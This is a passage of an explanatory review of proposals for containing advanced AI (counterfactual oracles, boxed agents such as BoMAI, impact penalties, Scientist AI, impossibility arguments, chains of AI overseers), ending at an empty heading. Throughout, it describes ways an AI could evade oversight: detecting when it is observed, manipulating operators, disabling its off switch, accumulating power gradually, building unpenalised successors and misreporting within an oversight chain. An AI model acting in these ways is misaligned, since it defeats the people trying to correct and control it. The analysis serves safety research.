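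In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero only in the erased cases, because it was predicting a world in which nobody had read its forecast. This is a drawback for investors but useful to anyone who wants warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will turn out to be wrong because someone acts on them. The paper also proposes erasing answers only in the imagined world the AI uses for planning, so nobody has to throw away real ones.

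The main objection is that something has to check the answer in the erased cases without anyone reading it. An oracle will give useful advice about whether a treatment works only if someone would test the treatment even after an erasure. If the oracle is asked to design a new AI, the automatic system might have to build and run that AI before any person had looked at the design. The counterfactual oracle is therefore badly suited to the questions that would drive self-improvement. People must also not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, since the first might then predict a world in which they read the second one's answer.

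Even a perfect reward doesn't guarantee that a trained AI will pursue only that reward. If the AI could detect when people were going to read its answer, it could behave differently then, and training it on cases where the answer is erased would not correct this. LawZero, a Canadian nonprofit that works on safe AI design, describes experiments in which language models detected disturbances that researchers had introduced into the models' internal activity. The researchers discuss whether similar signals could let a model detect that it is in training.

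### Worlds with no leaks

Chalmers's leakproof world would confine an AI to a simulation with its own physics. The AI could act within the simulation without affecting the real world, because nothing would get out. No information about the real world would get in either, so the AI wouldn't know there were people to manipulate.

But as Chalmers points out, an AI that nobody observes is useless, and observing it lets information out. Limiting what designers observe doesn't solve this problem. Designers could give the simulated inhabitants a disease like a human one and look only at a single light that came on when an inhabitant had cured it. The light would be almost harmless, but the designers would have to read the recipe to use the cure, and a useful recipe could be long enough to hide something harmful.

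Information can also get in without anyone sending it. The AI might infer from its own code and the rules of its world that somebody designed them, and for what purpose.

Simulated worlds therefore look more useful for testing AIs than for getting inventions out of them. A tester may need only a short answer, such as whether the AI attacked its neighbours when it had the chance. Testers learn the most from an AI that isn't yet clever enough to suspect it is being tested.

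### The boxed agent

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that would have no use for power outside its room. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen, types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. BoMAI works in episodes and chooses its actions only to maximise its reward in the current one. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns 0.

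If BoMAI persuaded the operator at step 60 of a 100-step episode to leave and help it take over a bank, the rewards for the episode would be final by the time the operator got there. BoMAI would also lose anything it could have earned in the last 40 steps, so it would do better to carry on with its task. The operator can still leave at the end with whatever BoMAI has produced, such as a proposal for cancer research.

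Cohen and colleagues found a gap in this reasoning. BoMAI has to learn where its reward comes from. The reward the operator gives matches the number the computer stores unless someone tampers with the memory, so BoMAI can't tell from experience which of the two is its reward. If it came to believe that its reward was the stored number, it might try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later change that number.

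Their remedy is to make BoMAI favour explanations of the world that need little memory during an episode. Each explanation's initial weight includes a factor of β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells it needs and β is a number between 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, ten extra cells divide the weight by 1,024. An explanation that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens should need less memory than one in which the outside world affects the current reward, because the latter has to represent that world during the episode.

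The safety theorem shows that, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI will, from some episode onwards, always plan with an explanation in which it can't raise its current reward by changing the outside world. Another theorem shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions.

The safety proof needs several assumptions:

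- The true description of the world is among the explanations BoMAI considers.
- Every dangerous explanation that is accurate enough needs more memory than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The room must also block every way for information to get out. The first assumption makes BoMAI impossible to run in practice, because it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues offer indirect evidence for the second assumption from a public leaderboard for AI agents, where the better agents used more memory in larger environments.

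The theorem's biggest weakness is that it guarantees safety only "from some episode onwards". An agent that was dangerous for its first million episodes and harmless ever after would satisfy it. A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), acknowledges that it can offer only informal claims about the earlier period. It argues that BoMAI would be safe once it learned that its rewards stop when the door opens. BoMAI would probably learn this simple fact before it gained the detailed knowledge of the outside world that it would need to be dangerous. That is plausible, but anyone who switched the machine on would be relying on this informal argument, not the theorem, for safety in the early episodes.

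BoMAI also earns its reward for convincing the operator, who may not notice that an answer is wrong. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people can find the mistake and try again. In the next episode, they could ask BoMAI for the best argument against its own proposal. Trying again works well for a drug that goes through trials before doctors use it. But if BoMAI's task were to design a more powerful AI, a convincing mistake might leave nobody able to try again.

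### Penalties on side effects

Oracles and boxed agents only produce text. For an AI that acts in the world, designers could penalise changes that its task doesn't require. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the AI the goal

U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ sets how much impact counts. An AI with the task of making paperclips would then make a few more of them and leave the rest of the Earth alone. The value of u needs a ceiling, or enough paperclips could make up for any amount of damage.

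R is hard to measure because every action changes something, and *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) calls a formal definition elusive. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest taking billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI would compare the probabilities of their values if it is switched on with the probabilities if it never is. An AI that took over the world would change a great many of these probabilities. This approach is attractive because designers don't have to specify what people value.

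But the penalty may also stop the AI from doing anything useful. Designers could start with a very large μ and lower it until the AI did something, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a single reduction might take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. In some cases there may be no safe setting, because people would notice and talk about any action at all.

A better option is to exempt the effect that people want from the penalty. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and the penalty compares only worlds in which the recommended stock did best. A random recommendation would succeed once in a thousand tries, so success is possible without the AI, which only makes it more likely. Any other large effect would still count against the AI. But the exemption is only as safe as the chosen effect, and few people would know how to exempt "a better AI" without exempting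 everything the better AI might do.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by how much an action changes what the agent could achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of extra goals that the agent doesn't have to pursue. A robot that breaks a vase becomes worse at every goal that involves the vase, and a robot that seizes a factory becomes better at many goals. AUP penalises both. The formula is

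R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here s is the current situation, a is an action and ∅ means doing nothing. R is the ordinary reward for the task, and R_AUP is that reward minus the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect on extra goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting slightly less. Σ means adding up over all the extra goals, and the vertical bars make increases and decreases count equally. λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

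In an invented example, three extra goals have values of 10, 6 and 4 if the agent does nothing, and 10, 9 and 1 if it acts. The changes add up to a penalty of 0 + 3 + 3 = 6, and the scale is 20. With λ at 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used, an action that earns 1 for the task scores 1 − 0.67 × 6/20, or about 0.80, after the penalty. In their experiments, reaching the target usually ended the episode and reduced every extra value to 0. The penalty then equalled the scale, so reaching the target scored 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. With λ above 1, the agent never went to the target.

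Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds with possible side effects, such as pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner or disabling the agent's off switch. An ordinary agent failed in three of the five, while the full version of AUP achieved the best outcome in all of them. They generated the extra goals at random, and in some tests as few as five were enough. To discourage the agent from disabling its off switch, AUP had to penalize increases in ability as well as decreases, because an agent that avoids shutdown can achieve more than one that is off.

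Turner later reported in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the method also works in complex environments. Researchers have since tried related penalties on language models. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), AI agents could do each other favours that sometimes harmed an absent team. A penalty on such harm reduced the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. The agents became safer partly by helping less, as the rate of favours fell from 77.5 to 70.5 percent.

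Choosing λ is also largely guesswork. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust λ automatically after each good or bad outcome to keep the long-run rate of bad outcomes below a chosen target. This helps with ordinary mistakes, but a low average rate offers little protection if a single failure could be permanent.

### What to compare the world with

A penalty on change needs a baseline to measure the change from. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that in this research the baseline is a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard of good performance. A poorly chosen baseline can still give the agent a reason to do harm. Turner and colleagues compare three baselines.

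| Baseline | What the agent compares its effects with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the beginning | The agent interferes with normal changes, such as a pallet on its way to a worker |
| Inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back to break |
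| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent did nothing from now on | The agent may pay too little for delayed or gradual effects |

Turner and colleagues chose stepwise inaction, but a simple version of it failed to stop the agent from disabling its off switch. Suppose the agent's only extra goal is to stay switched on, which earns 1 per step, and people will switch it off unless it disables the switch within two steps. If each later step counts 0.4 percent less than the one before, staying on forever is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling it immediately is the difference, which is only 1 before scaling.

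The version that succeeded looked several steps ahead. If the agent keeps doing nothing, it ends up switched off with a value of 0, so the penalty for disabling the switch is 250. This works only if the agent's model predicts the effects correctly and looks far enough ahead. The agents in the experiment had perfect models and looked nine steps ahead, whereas an AI that wanted to take over might make preparations that had no visible effect for months.

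### Many small effects

The formula also penalizes an agent too little for gaining power gradually. Suppose each action raises every extra value by 1 percent compared with doing nothing, and the increases last. The penalty for each action is then 0.01λ, because SCALE grows with the agent's power. After 700 such actions, the agent would be about 1,000 times as powerful, and its total penalty would be 7λ. The penalty for a single action with the same result would be about 1,000λ. Designers could avoid this problem with a scale that didn't grow with the agent's power, but they would have to choose one that suited both a weak AI and a very strong one.

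Several AIs can also have a large effect together while each stays within its limit. Armstrong and Levinstein show how people might use this deliberately. In their example, two AIs aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, one supplying the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each acts as if the other were switched off. With only one coordinate, the laser would miss, so neither AI expects to have much impact, yet together they deflect the asteroid.

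Harmful effects could add up in the same way. If 100 copies of an AI each took control of 1 percent of the world's computing power, each might look fairly modest, but together they would control all of it. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist. This might stop the AIs from deliberately dividing up a plan, but it can't limit their combined effect, because the laser works through the same kind of indifference. Someone would have to measure the total effect and penalize every copy for it.

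### Penalties and successors

For a seed AI, an impact penalty is of little use unless it survives self-improvement. Armstrong and Levinstein give a reason to think it would. An AI that wants to have little impact should also want its successors to have little impact, because a successor without the penalty might change the whole world. They don't find this fully reassuring, because the AI calculates the penalty, R, using its own estimates of probability. If it rewrote the part of itself that makes those estimates, or even the part that prepares the information for them, it could change what counts as impact without changing the formula. They also expect an AI to try to change any goal that isn't an ordinary utility function (a fixed ranking of outcomes), and they say R isn't one.

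AUP has a different weakness, because it measures only what the agent itself could achieve. An agent could build a separate, much more powerful AI that pursues the task without any penalty. The new AI could then restrain its maker so that the maker could achieve exactly as much as if it had built nothing. The maker's extra values would hardly change, so its penalty would be close to zero, while the new AI would be free to do anything.

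Designers could count a successor's abilities as the agent's own. They would then need a definition of "successor" that covered a copy of the agent, a program it wrote, and an AI that engineers built on the agent's advice. The agents in the grid worlds could only move and push things, so those experiments provide no evidence about successors.

### Scientist AI

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio proposes building a powerful AI without goals, rather than trying to limit its goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this Scientist AI. It would explain observations and estimate probabilities but not act. People could use it to speed up science, check what other AIs propose to do, and help build more intelligent AIs safely. To avoid influencing events through its forecasts, it could make predictions for an imagined world in which it didn't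 exist. A counterfactual oracle avoids self-fulfilling prophecies in much the same way.

Bengio and colleagues think that language models can pick up hidden goals both from learning to imitate text by people, who have goals, and from further training that rewards answers people like. LawZero, which is developing Scientist AI, relies on two main safeguards. The first, contextualization, rewrites the training data so that a claim on a website becomes the fact that a certain author made the claim. The AI separately estimates the probability that the claim is true. The second, consequence invariance, means that training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. The AI could then predict what a liar will say without learning to lie.

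As a guardrail, the AI would estimate the probability that an action will do harm, and ordinary software would block the action if the estimate were too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The paper recommends combining the predictor with independent checks, because a good forecast doesn't control anything by itself.

LawZero announced a formal safety case in July 2026 in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. The argument itself is in a paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. In simplified notation, its main result is

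probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × r

Among the predictors that training could produce, some share at each level of performance on the training objective would be dangerous, and r is the largest such share. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. With made-up values of one in a billion for r and 1,000 for C, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect r to be tiny because a predictor could cause a major disaster only by underestimating harm in a coordinated way, usually across many questions. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards a predictor for doing this.

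These are reasons to expect small numbers, but they aren't measurements. The paper lists requirements for contextualization but doesn't give a finished method. The result doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, malicious questions or several predictors working together. It measures danger by what a perfect reasoner would expect from the training data. If the data contain too little about a new hazard, even a perfectly honest predictor could underestimate it, and nobody has data on how a superintelligence behaves.

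Bengio and colleagues also concede that a network might encode beliefs it can't put into words, and that a hidden planner inside it might use them. They argue that such a planner would have to either show up in the system's explanations or cause a pattern of errors that training penalises. This depends on the training objective catching the pattern, which no one has yet tested on a powerful system.

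*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the proposal doesn't address the consequences of success. For example, people could easily turn an honest predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve some goal, carrying it out and reporting the result. A short program could automate these steps. Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't prevent this, and would put any planning in separate software that people can inspect and the predictor can check.

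The same method would work for self-improvement. Researchers could ask the predictor which change to its design would make the next version more capable, build that version and repeat the question. Bengio and colleagues see helping to build superintelligence as one of the main uses of Scientist AI, because they think its help would be safer than an agent's. But an honest predictor would have no preference about how fast the process went or when it stopped, so the researchers would have to set those limits.

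## Is containing a superintelligence impossible in principle?

The measures described so far all have gaps that better engineering might close. Some writers argue, however, that no method could ever contain a superintelligence. The best-known argument of this kind uses computability theory, the study of what computers can and cannot work out. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) presents this argument, developing their 2016 preprint of the same name.

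### The halting problem

Some programs eventually halt, such as one that counts to ten and stops, while others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever halt. Running the program settles this only if it halts, because a program that is still running after a year might stop a second later.

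Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will halt or run forever. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the predictor on a copy of itself and then does the opposite of what was predicted. If the predictor outputs "halts", the program loops forever, and if it outputs "runs forever", the program halts. The prediction is wrong in both cases, so no predictor can always be right.

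### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives the state of the world, D, as its input and acts on the world. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a test, Harm(R, D), that decides whether running R on D will harm people. They call this the harming problem and show that no test can solve it for every program and input:

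1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, carries out an instruction that harms people.
3. T only computes and is isolated from the world, so it harms nobody by itself. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly if T halts.
4. A perfect test for harm would answer "harmful" for HaltHarm if T halts and "harmless" if T runs forever.
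5. The test would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. So there is no perfect test for harm.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example in which opening a safe stands for the harm. A program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture holds that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true.

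To apply the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program and that its programming language must include at least one instruction that harms people. They conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable", meaning that no single algorithm solves every instance of it.

The proof about harm is correct. It is a case of Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem that no general method can decide any non-trivial question about what programs do. The conclusion about containment is more doubtful, though the journal version is worded somewhat more carefully than the preprint. It says that "total containment" is impossible, and that approximate checks might make errors very rare but never eliminate them.

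### What the proof leaves open

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, objects that the proof concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers work with particular ones. No method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable.

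The added assumption fails to close this gap because an AI that *could* simulate any program doesn't have to run every program. CSER suggests that engineers could build it never to run arbitrary ones. A person with pencil and paper could also follow the steps of any program, but people have reasons for choosing which steps to follow. CSER concedes that the effects of a complex AI may still be very hard to predict in practice.

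In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) agrees that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs", but expects the first general AI to be close to arbitrary anyway. He notes that a large machine learning conference might have 10,000 attendees and its safety workshop 100. Even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the others, they would have only about a 9 percent chance of building the first general AI, leaving a 91 percent chance that nobody designed it with safety in mind.

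Workshop attendance is weak evidence of how companies design their systems. A carelessly designed AI is still one particular program, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving things about it, though doing so may be extremely difficult.

The definition of "containable" also requires the control strategy to let every harmless program run. A more cautious checker could be safe without meeting this requirement, by refusing everything it cannot prove harmless. It would never approve a harmful program, but it would refuse the Goldbach program, perhaps unnecessarily. Pérez-Acle proves that any such checker must refuse some safe programs. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, however, the hard cases were not typical. They come mainly from programs written to defeat the checker. A hostile AI could write such programs, but a cautious checker would refuse them.

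Isolation can work without a test for harm. Step 3 of the proof already relies on this, because it counts T as harmless, whatever T computes, on the grounds that T cannot affect the world. If engineers could isolate a whole AI as completely as the proof isolates T, they would not need to predict what it would do. Real isolation may fail because the hardware is faulty or someone persuades the guards, and Chalmers's objection that a useful AI must let some information out still stands, but none of these problems follows from the halting problem.

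### A proof of harmlessness and what it costs

In a toy case, an AI controls a pump that fills a 100-litre tank, and the only harm to prevent is an overflow. The tank starts empty, and *w* is the number of litres pumped so far. Every hour the AI has one second to request an amount *x*. A small outer program, which the AI cannot change, pumps *x* litres if *x* is a non-negative number and *w* + *x* is at most 100. If the request breaks these rules or comes too late, the program pumps nothing.

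At the start, *w* is 0. After each request, the outer program either leaves *w* alone or adds an amount that keeps it at 100 or below, so *w* never exceeds 100. The tank can't overflow because it never contains more than the pump has put in. This is true however intelligent the AI is and however many hours it runs, and proving it doesn't require knowing what the AI is computing or whether it would ever halt without the time limit.

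The restriction greatly reduces how much water the system can supply. If a household uses 40 litres a day, *w* reaches 100 after two and a half days and the pump stops for good, even though the tank is empty. With a sensor to measure the water level, the controller could refill the tank and supply 14,600 litres in a year instead of 100, but the proof would then depend on the sensor being right. The proof also only rules out overflowing. The AI could still leave the tank dry, or use the amounts it requests to send someone a message.

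The outer program is a version of a filter that Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. A "judge" checks each output of an AI that always halts, and replaces any output it rejects with a harmless dummy output. In the toy case, the judge is a single inequality and the dummy is a request for no water. For a superintelligence, the judge would have to recognise harm to people in general, and Melo and colleagues admit that defining such a judge is the main difficulty.

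### Finite memory and time limits

Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory and time, which no real computer has. A machine with M bits of memory can be in at most 2^M states. If it runs for more than 2^M steps without halting or receiving new input, it must have repeated a state and will run forever. The halting problem is therefore solvable for any given finite machine, as is any other question that checking all its states would answer.

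Melo and colleagues point out that an ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers always halts, so in theory engineers could test it on every possible input. Usually this would take far too long. A 20-bit input has only about a million possible values, but for a 100-bit input, enough for about 12 characters of text, testing a billion values per second would take about 40 trillion years.

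Setting a time limit has a similar drawback. Pérez-Acle proves that a limit makes every rule checkable, but that a checker that is always correct must spend almost the whole time limit on at least some programs, so no general shortcut is much faster than running the program and watching it.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) objects to Melo and colleagues on different grounds. It accepts that someone could exhaustively check any one finite system, but uses a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot to argue that no single method can certify safety for every finite system. But a developer only has to certify the system it is about to switch on.

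*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more optimistic result for short periods. In its model, no method can certify that an arbitrary agent will stay safe forever, but an efficient one can check its safety over a fixed number of steps. This would be useful if people did switch the agent off at the end of that period, though its output could still cause harm later. For example, an AI might run for an hour and produce a dangerous design that somebody builds a year afterwards.

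### Designing AIs that people can prove things about

Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build guarantees into an AI's architecture instead of trying to establish them afterwards. Developers would start with components that have a proven property and join them only in ways that preserve it. This method allows for infinitely many systems, each proven to have the property.

Halting is harder to guarantee for agents. A language model that produces a single answer is certain to halt, but an agent calls the model repeatedly, and that loop may never end. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the whole system to halt after a fixed number of steps. A computer could then, in principle, determine whether the AI is safe, but they stress that the counter doesn't make it safe.

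Alfonseca and colleagues considered and dismissed restricted designs. They write that engineers have proved things about programs for tasks such as train scheduling, but that a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change would need a general programming language and the state of the world as its input. That may well be true, but it is a judgement about what makes an AI useful, not part of the theorem. CSER gives the example of an operating system that researchers have proved correct, which suggests that such proofs are possible for more than train scheduling programs.

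Since then, AIs have become much better at writing proofs. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, connect this with the breach of Hugging Face. A program is secure if no attack on it exists, and no list of failed attacks can establish that. A better AI attacker would find more of the existing flaws, but its failure to find any would still not prove, in general, that none exist. A proof of security would show this, and a simple program can check a proof even if it comes from an untrusted AI. In October 2026 OpenAI published more than 700 manuscripts of AI-generated mathematical proofs, many with versions that a computer can check.

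Provable designs therefore look more practical than they did in 2021. But nobody has written an exact definition of "harmless", so there is not yet a precise statement to prove, as there is for a mathematical conjecture. Kang and Kim also warn that a proof of safety moves the remaining risk elsewhere. In the tank example, the pump and the computer may not behave as the proof assumes.

Hasan (2026) proves in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that no fixed verifier can certify every system that obeys a policy once systems become complex enough. Complexity here means the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the system. Some very complex systems are still easy to certify, such as a program that prints one line and stops, followed by a billion random digits that it never uses. Hasan recommends that each system come with its own proof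 that it obeys the policy. A seed AI would then need a new proof whenever its design changed in a way that affected the old one.

Yampolskiy cites Löb's theorem as a further obstacle. It implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that its own proofs are reliable, so an AI might be unable to prove that a successor using the same reasoning was safe. The tank's outer program avoids this problem because its proof doesn't depend on any assumptions about the AI inside. Engineers could replace the AI with any successor whose only power was to request water, and the tank still wouldn't overflow.

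### Vinge's argument from speed

Other arguments for impossibility don't use computability. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, replies to the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, calls confinement "intrinsically impractical" and asks readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited access to data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. The argument is roughly this:

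1. The confined mind thinks a million times faster than its keepers.
2. The keepers receive its advice and sometimes act on it.
3. Given years of its own time, it could devise helpful advice that would also set it free.
4. Therefore confinement would fail.

At that speed, a year of thought takes about 32 seconds of the keepers' time, and a week gives the prisoner about 19,000 years.

None of this is proved, and the argument depends most on the third premise, which assumes that a way out exists. Unlimited time to think doesn't help someone win at noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent. Thinking faster also doesn't let the AI send more messages. If the keepers read one page a week, the AI has 52 chances a year to influence them and learn how they react. The keepers also control the computer, so they could run it for one minute, which would give the AI about two years to think, then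 pause it for a month while they studied the result.

These replies weaken the argument but don't refute it. Nobody understands people or computer security well enough to guard a prisoner perfectly, and one page of subtle advice may be enough for it to escape. Vinge also thought speed was the lesser problem. He called a human-like mind that only ran faster "weak superhumanity", and doubted that a dog could reach any human insight even by thinking for a thousand years. A strongly superhuman mind might differ from its keepers as much as people differ from dogs, and the keepers could then hardly list the kinds of escape they had to prevent.

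Vinge considers building strict rules into the AI as an alternative to physical confinement. He argues that rules strict enough to be safe would make the AI clearly less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous versions. The toy tank supports the claim about capability, since the safe controller supplied less than 1 percent of the water. The claim about competition is a prediction about companies and governments, which could in principle agree to accept less capable AI.

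### Yampolskiy's claim that advanced AI is uncontrollable

Yampolskiy goes further and argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI by any method, including giving it good goals. He distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a self-driving car. Under explicit control, when the passenger tells the car to stop, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would be good for them.

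He argues that none of the four types of control guarantees both safety and control. He challenges explicit control with a paradox in which an AI given the order "Disobey!" disobeys whether or not it follows the order. Delegated control leaves the AI in charge, and the other two types are compromises.

The paradox shows that no AI can obey every possible order, but neither can any soldier or servant, and this limit doesn't help an AI gain power. Containment also doesn't depend on obedience, because it restricts what an AI can do whether or not the AI follows orders.

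His wider case draws on many fields, but its core has four premises:

1. To control an AI, people must be able to predict it, or must have a controller at least as intelligent as it is.
2. People cannot predict a superintelligence.
3. A controller that intelligent would itself need controlling.
4. When human survival is at stake, only complete safety is enough.

From these it follows that people cannot safely control a superintelligence.

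Yampolskiy offers a proof of the second premise. Anyone who could predict every decision of a superintelligence could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. At most, this shows that nobody can predict *all* its decisions. The designer of the tank can't predict any request but knows that the water will never overflow. This example also counts against the first premise, because the outer program is far less intelligent than the AI it limits.

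Yampolskiy makes a similar argument from a theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which holds that the simplest fully successful regulator of a system must be a model of that system. He argues that people can't regulate a superintelligence because they can't model it. But the outer program regulates the tank, not the AI, and its model of the tank is the single number *w*. A container has to model whatever it protects, which is easy for a tank. An AI that advises governments, however, can affect almost everything people care about, and nobody has an adequate model of that. Yampolskiy's conclusion is therefore much more plausible for an AI with wide access to the world than for a tightly restricted one.

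He also writes that there seems to be no evidence that a less intelligent agent can control a more intelligent one indefinitely. Babies get their parents to look after them, but they don't control them. This is reasonable grounds for pessimism, although there is also no evidence that such control is impossible, since there has never been a superintelligence to contain.

The fourth premise is a choice about how reliable containment must be. Suppose a containment system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year. The chance of at least one failure is about 2 percent over 20 years but 63 percent over 1,000 years, so Yampolskiy is right that a small risk matters if people must rely on containment forever. But if people could halve the risk every year, the total chance of failure would never exceed 0.2 percent. Alfonseca and colleagues establish only that the error rate is always above zero,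 which doesn't make failure certain.

More recently, in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) used the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that perfect alignment and full control are impossible once AI becomes sufficiently general. They favor having many AIs with different aims, so that those closest to human interests can keep any single one from dominating. In their experiments, language models debated ten ethical topics while some participants tried to change the others' opinions. Openly available models shifted their views more often than proprietary ones. The experiments didn't test whether a group of AIs could stop one of its members from seizing power.

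## AIs that restrain other AIs

The barriers described so far depend on people to build them, watch them and decide when to tighten them. This is a weakness if the confined AI is much more intelligent than the people guarding it. AI enforcement uses other AIs as guards, since they might be able to follow another AI's reasoning and work at its speed.

An AI at any stage, from a seed AI to a superintelligence, could be an enforcer, though Barrett and Baum expect more intelligent AIs to be better at it. Their two conditions are that the enforcer be motivated to stop the rival and able to do so. An AI may understand a rival's plan but have no reason to interfere, or be willing to interfere but not understand the plan.

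The enforcer also has to act in time, because its ability to stop a rival can shrink as the rival improves itself. An enforcer that could easily stop a rival in March may be unable to by June.

### A chain of overseers

Armstrong (2008) argues in *Chaining God* that people could guide a supremely intelligent AI through intermediaries, though he accepts that the idea of people guiding such an AI "seems ridiculous". People first build an AI slightly more intelligent than themselves and examine it until they trust it. That AI then examines a slightly more intelligent one, which examines the next, and so on. The most powerful AI mainly predicts how the world would turn out under different moral systems, and people decide which outcomes they would accept. Armstrong thinks this division of labour suits people, who are bad at predicting the consequences of some decisions but good at judging them.

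In the abstract of a talk, Armstrong says that the method reduces the hard problem of making AIs friendly to the somewhat easier problem of trust. The best argument for the chain is that people only have to decide whether one AI, not much cleverer than they are, is trustworthy, instead of writing down everything they value. Each AI higher up has a similarly small gap in intelligence to bridge.

According to *AGI Chaining*, by TerminalAwareness, Kaj_Sotala and Alex_Altair, Armstrong also planned for failures. If any AI in the chain reports that it or another is untrustworthy, people collect diagnostic information and start from scratch. They also start again if the chain passes every check but behaves badly. If the chain can prevent people from shutting it down, they can only negotiate. If a link fails without anyone noticing, people are probably doomed.

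One dishonest AI in the chain could misreport everything above it, so every check has to work. Suppose the most powerful AI has to be 1,000 times as capable as people. If each AI is twice as capable as the one that checks it, the chain needs 10 checks, and if each is only 10 percent more capable, it needs 73. If any one check has a 5 percent chance of failing (a figure made up for illustration), the chain of 10 has about a 60 percent chance of holding. The chain of 73 does better only if the smaller steps cut the chance of failure per check to below about 0.7 percent, roughly a seventh of what it was.

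Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that an AI can reliably judge a more intelligent one. They add that communication between the AIs in the chain could break down, and that the chain needs a trustworthy AI at the bottom, which may be no easier to build than a trustworthy superintelligence. That last objection seems too strong, because people can test a weak AI many times and survive their mistakes, which they may not be able to do with a superintelligence. But the chain does require people to build many safe AIs instead of one.

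*How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* defends a similar process, in which AIs that imitate a trusted researcher first do three-month tasks and then work together on six-month ones. It argues that each change is small, and that faithful imitations would watch for any decline in their own goals or reasoning. For example, they could keep a varied population of AIs that would go wrong in slightly different ways. Getting from three months of work to a thousand years takes only 12 doublings. But the AIs at each stage must rely on work that no earlier stage could have done, and the argument assumes that the first imitations are faithful.

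Armstrong's chain would also be slow, because each AI has to be simple enough for its predecessor to understand. A competitor who skipped the checks would get ahead. The chain could make one developer's AI safer, but it couldn't stop another developer's AI.

### A community of equals

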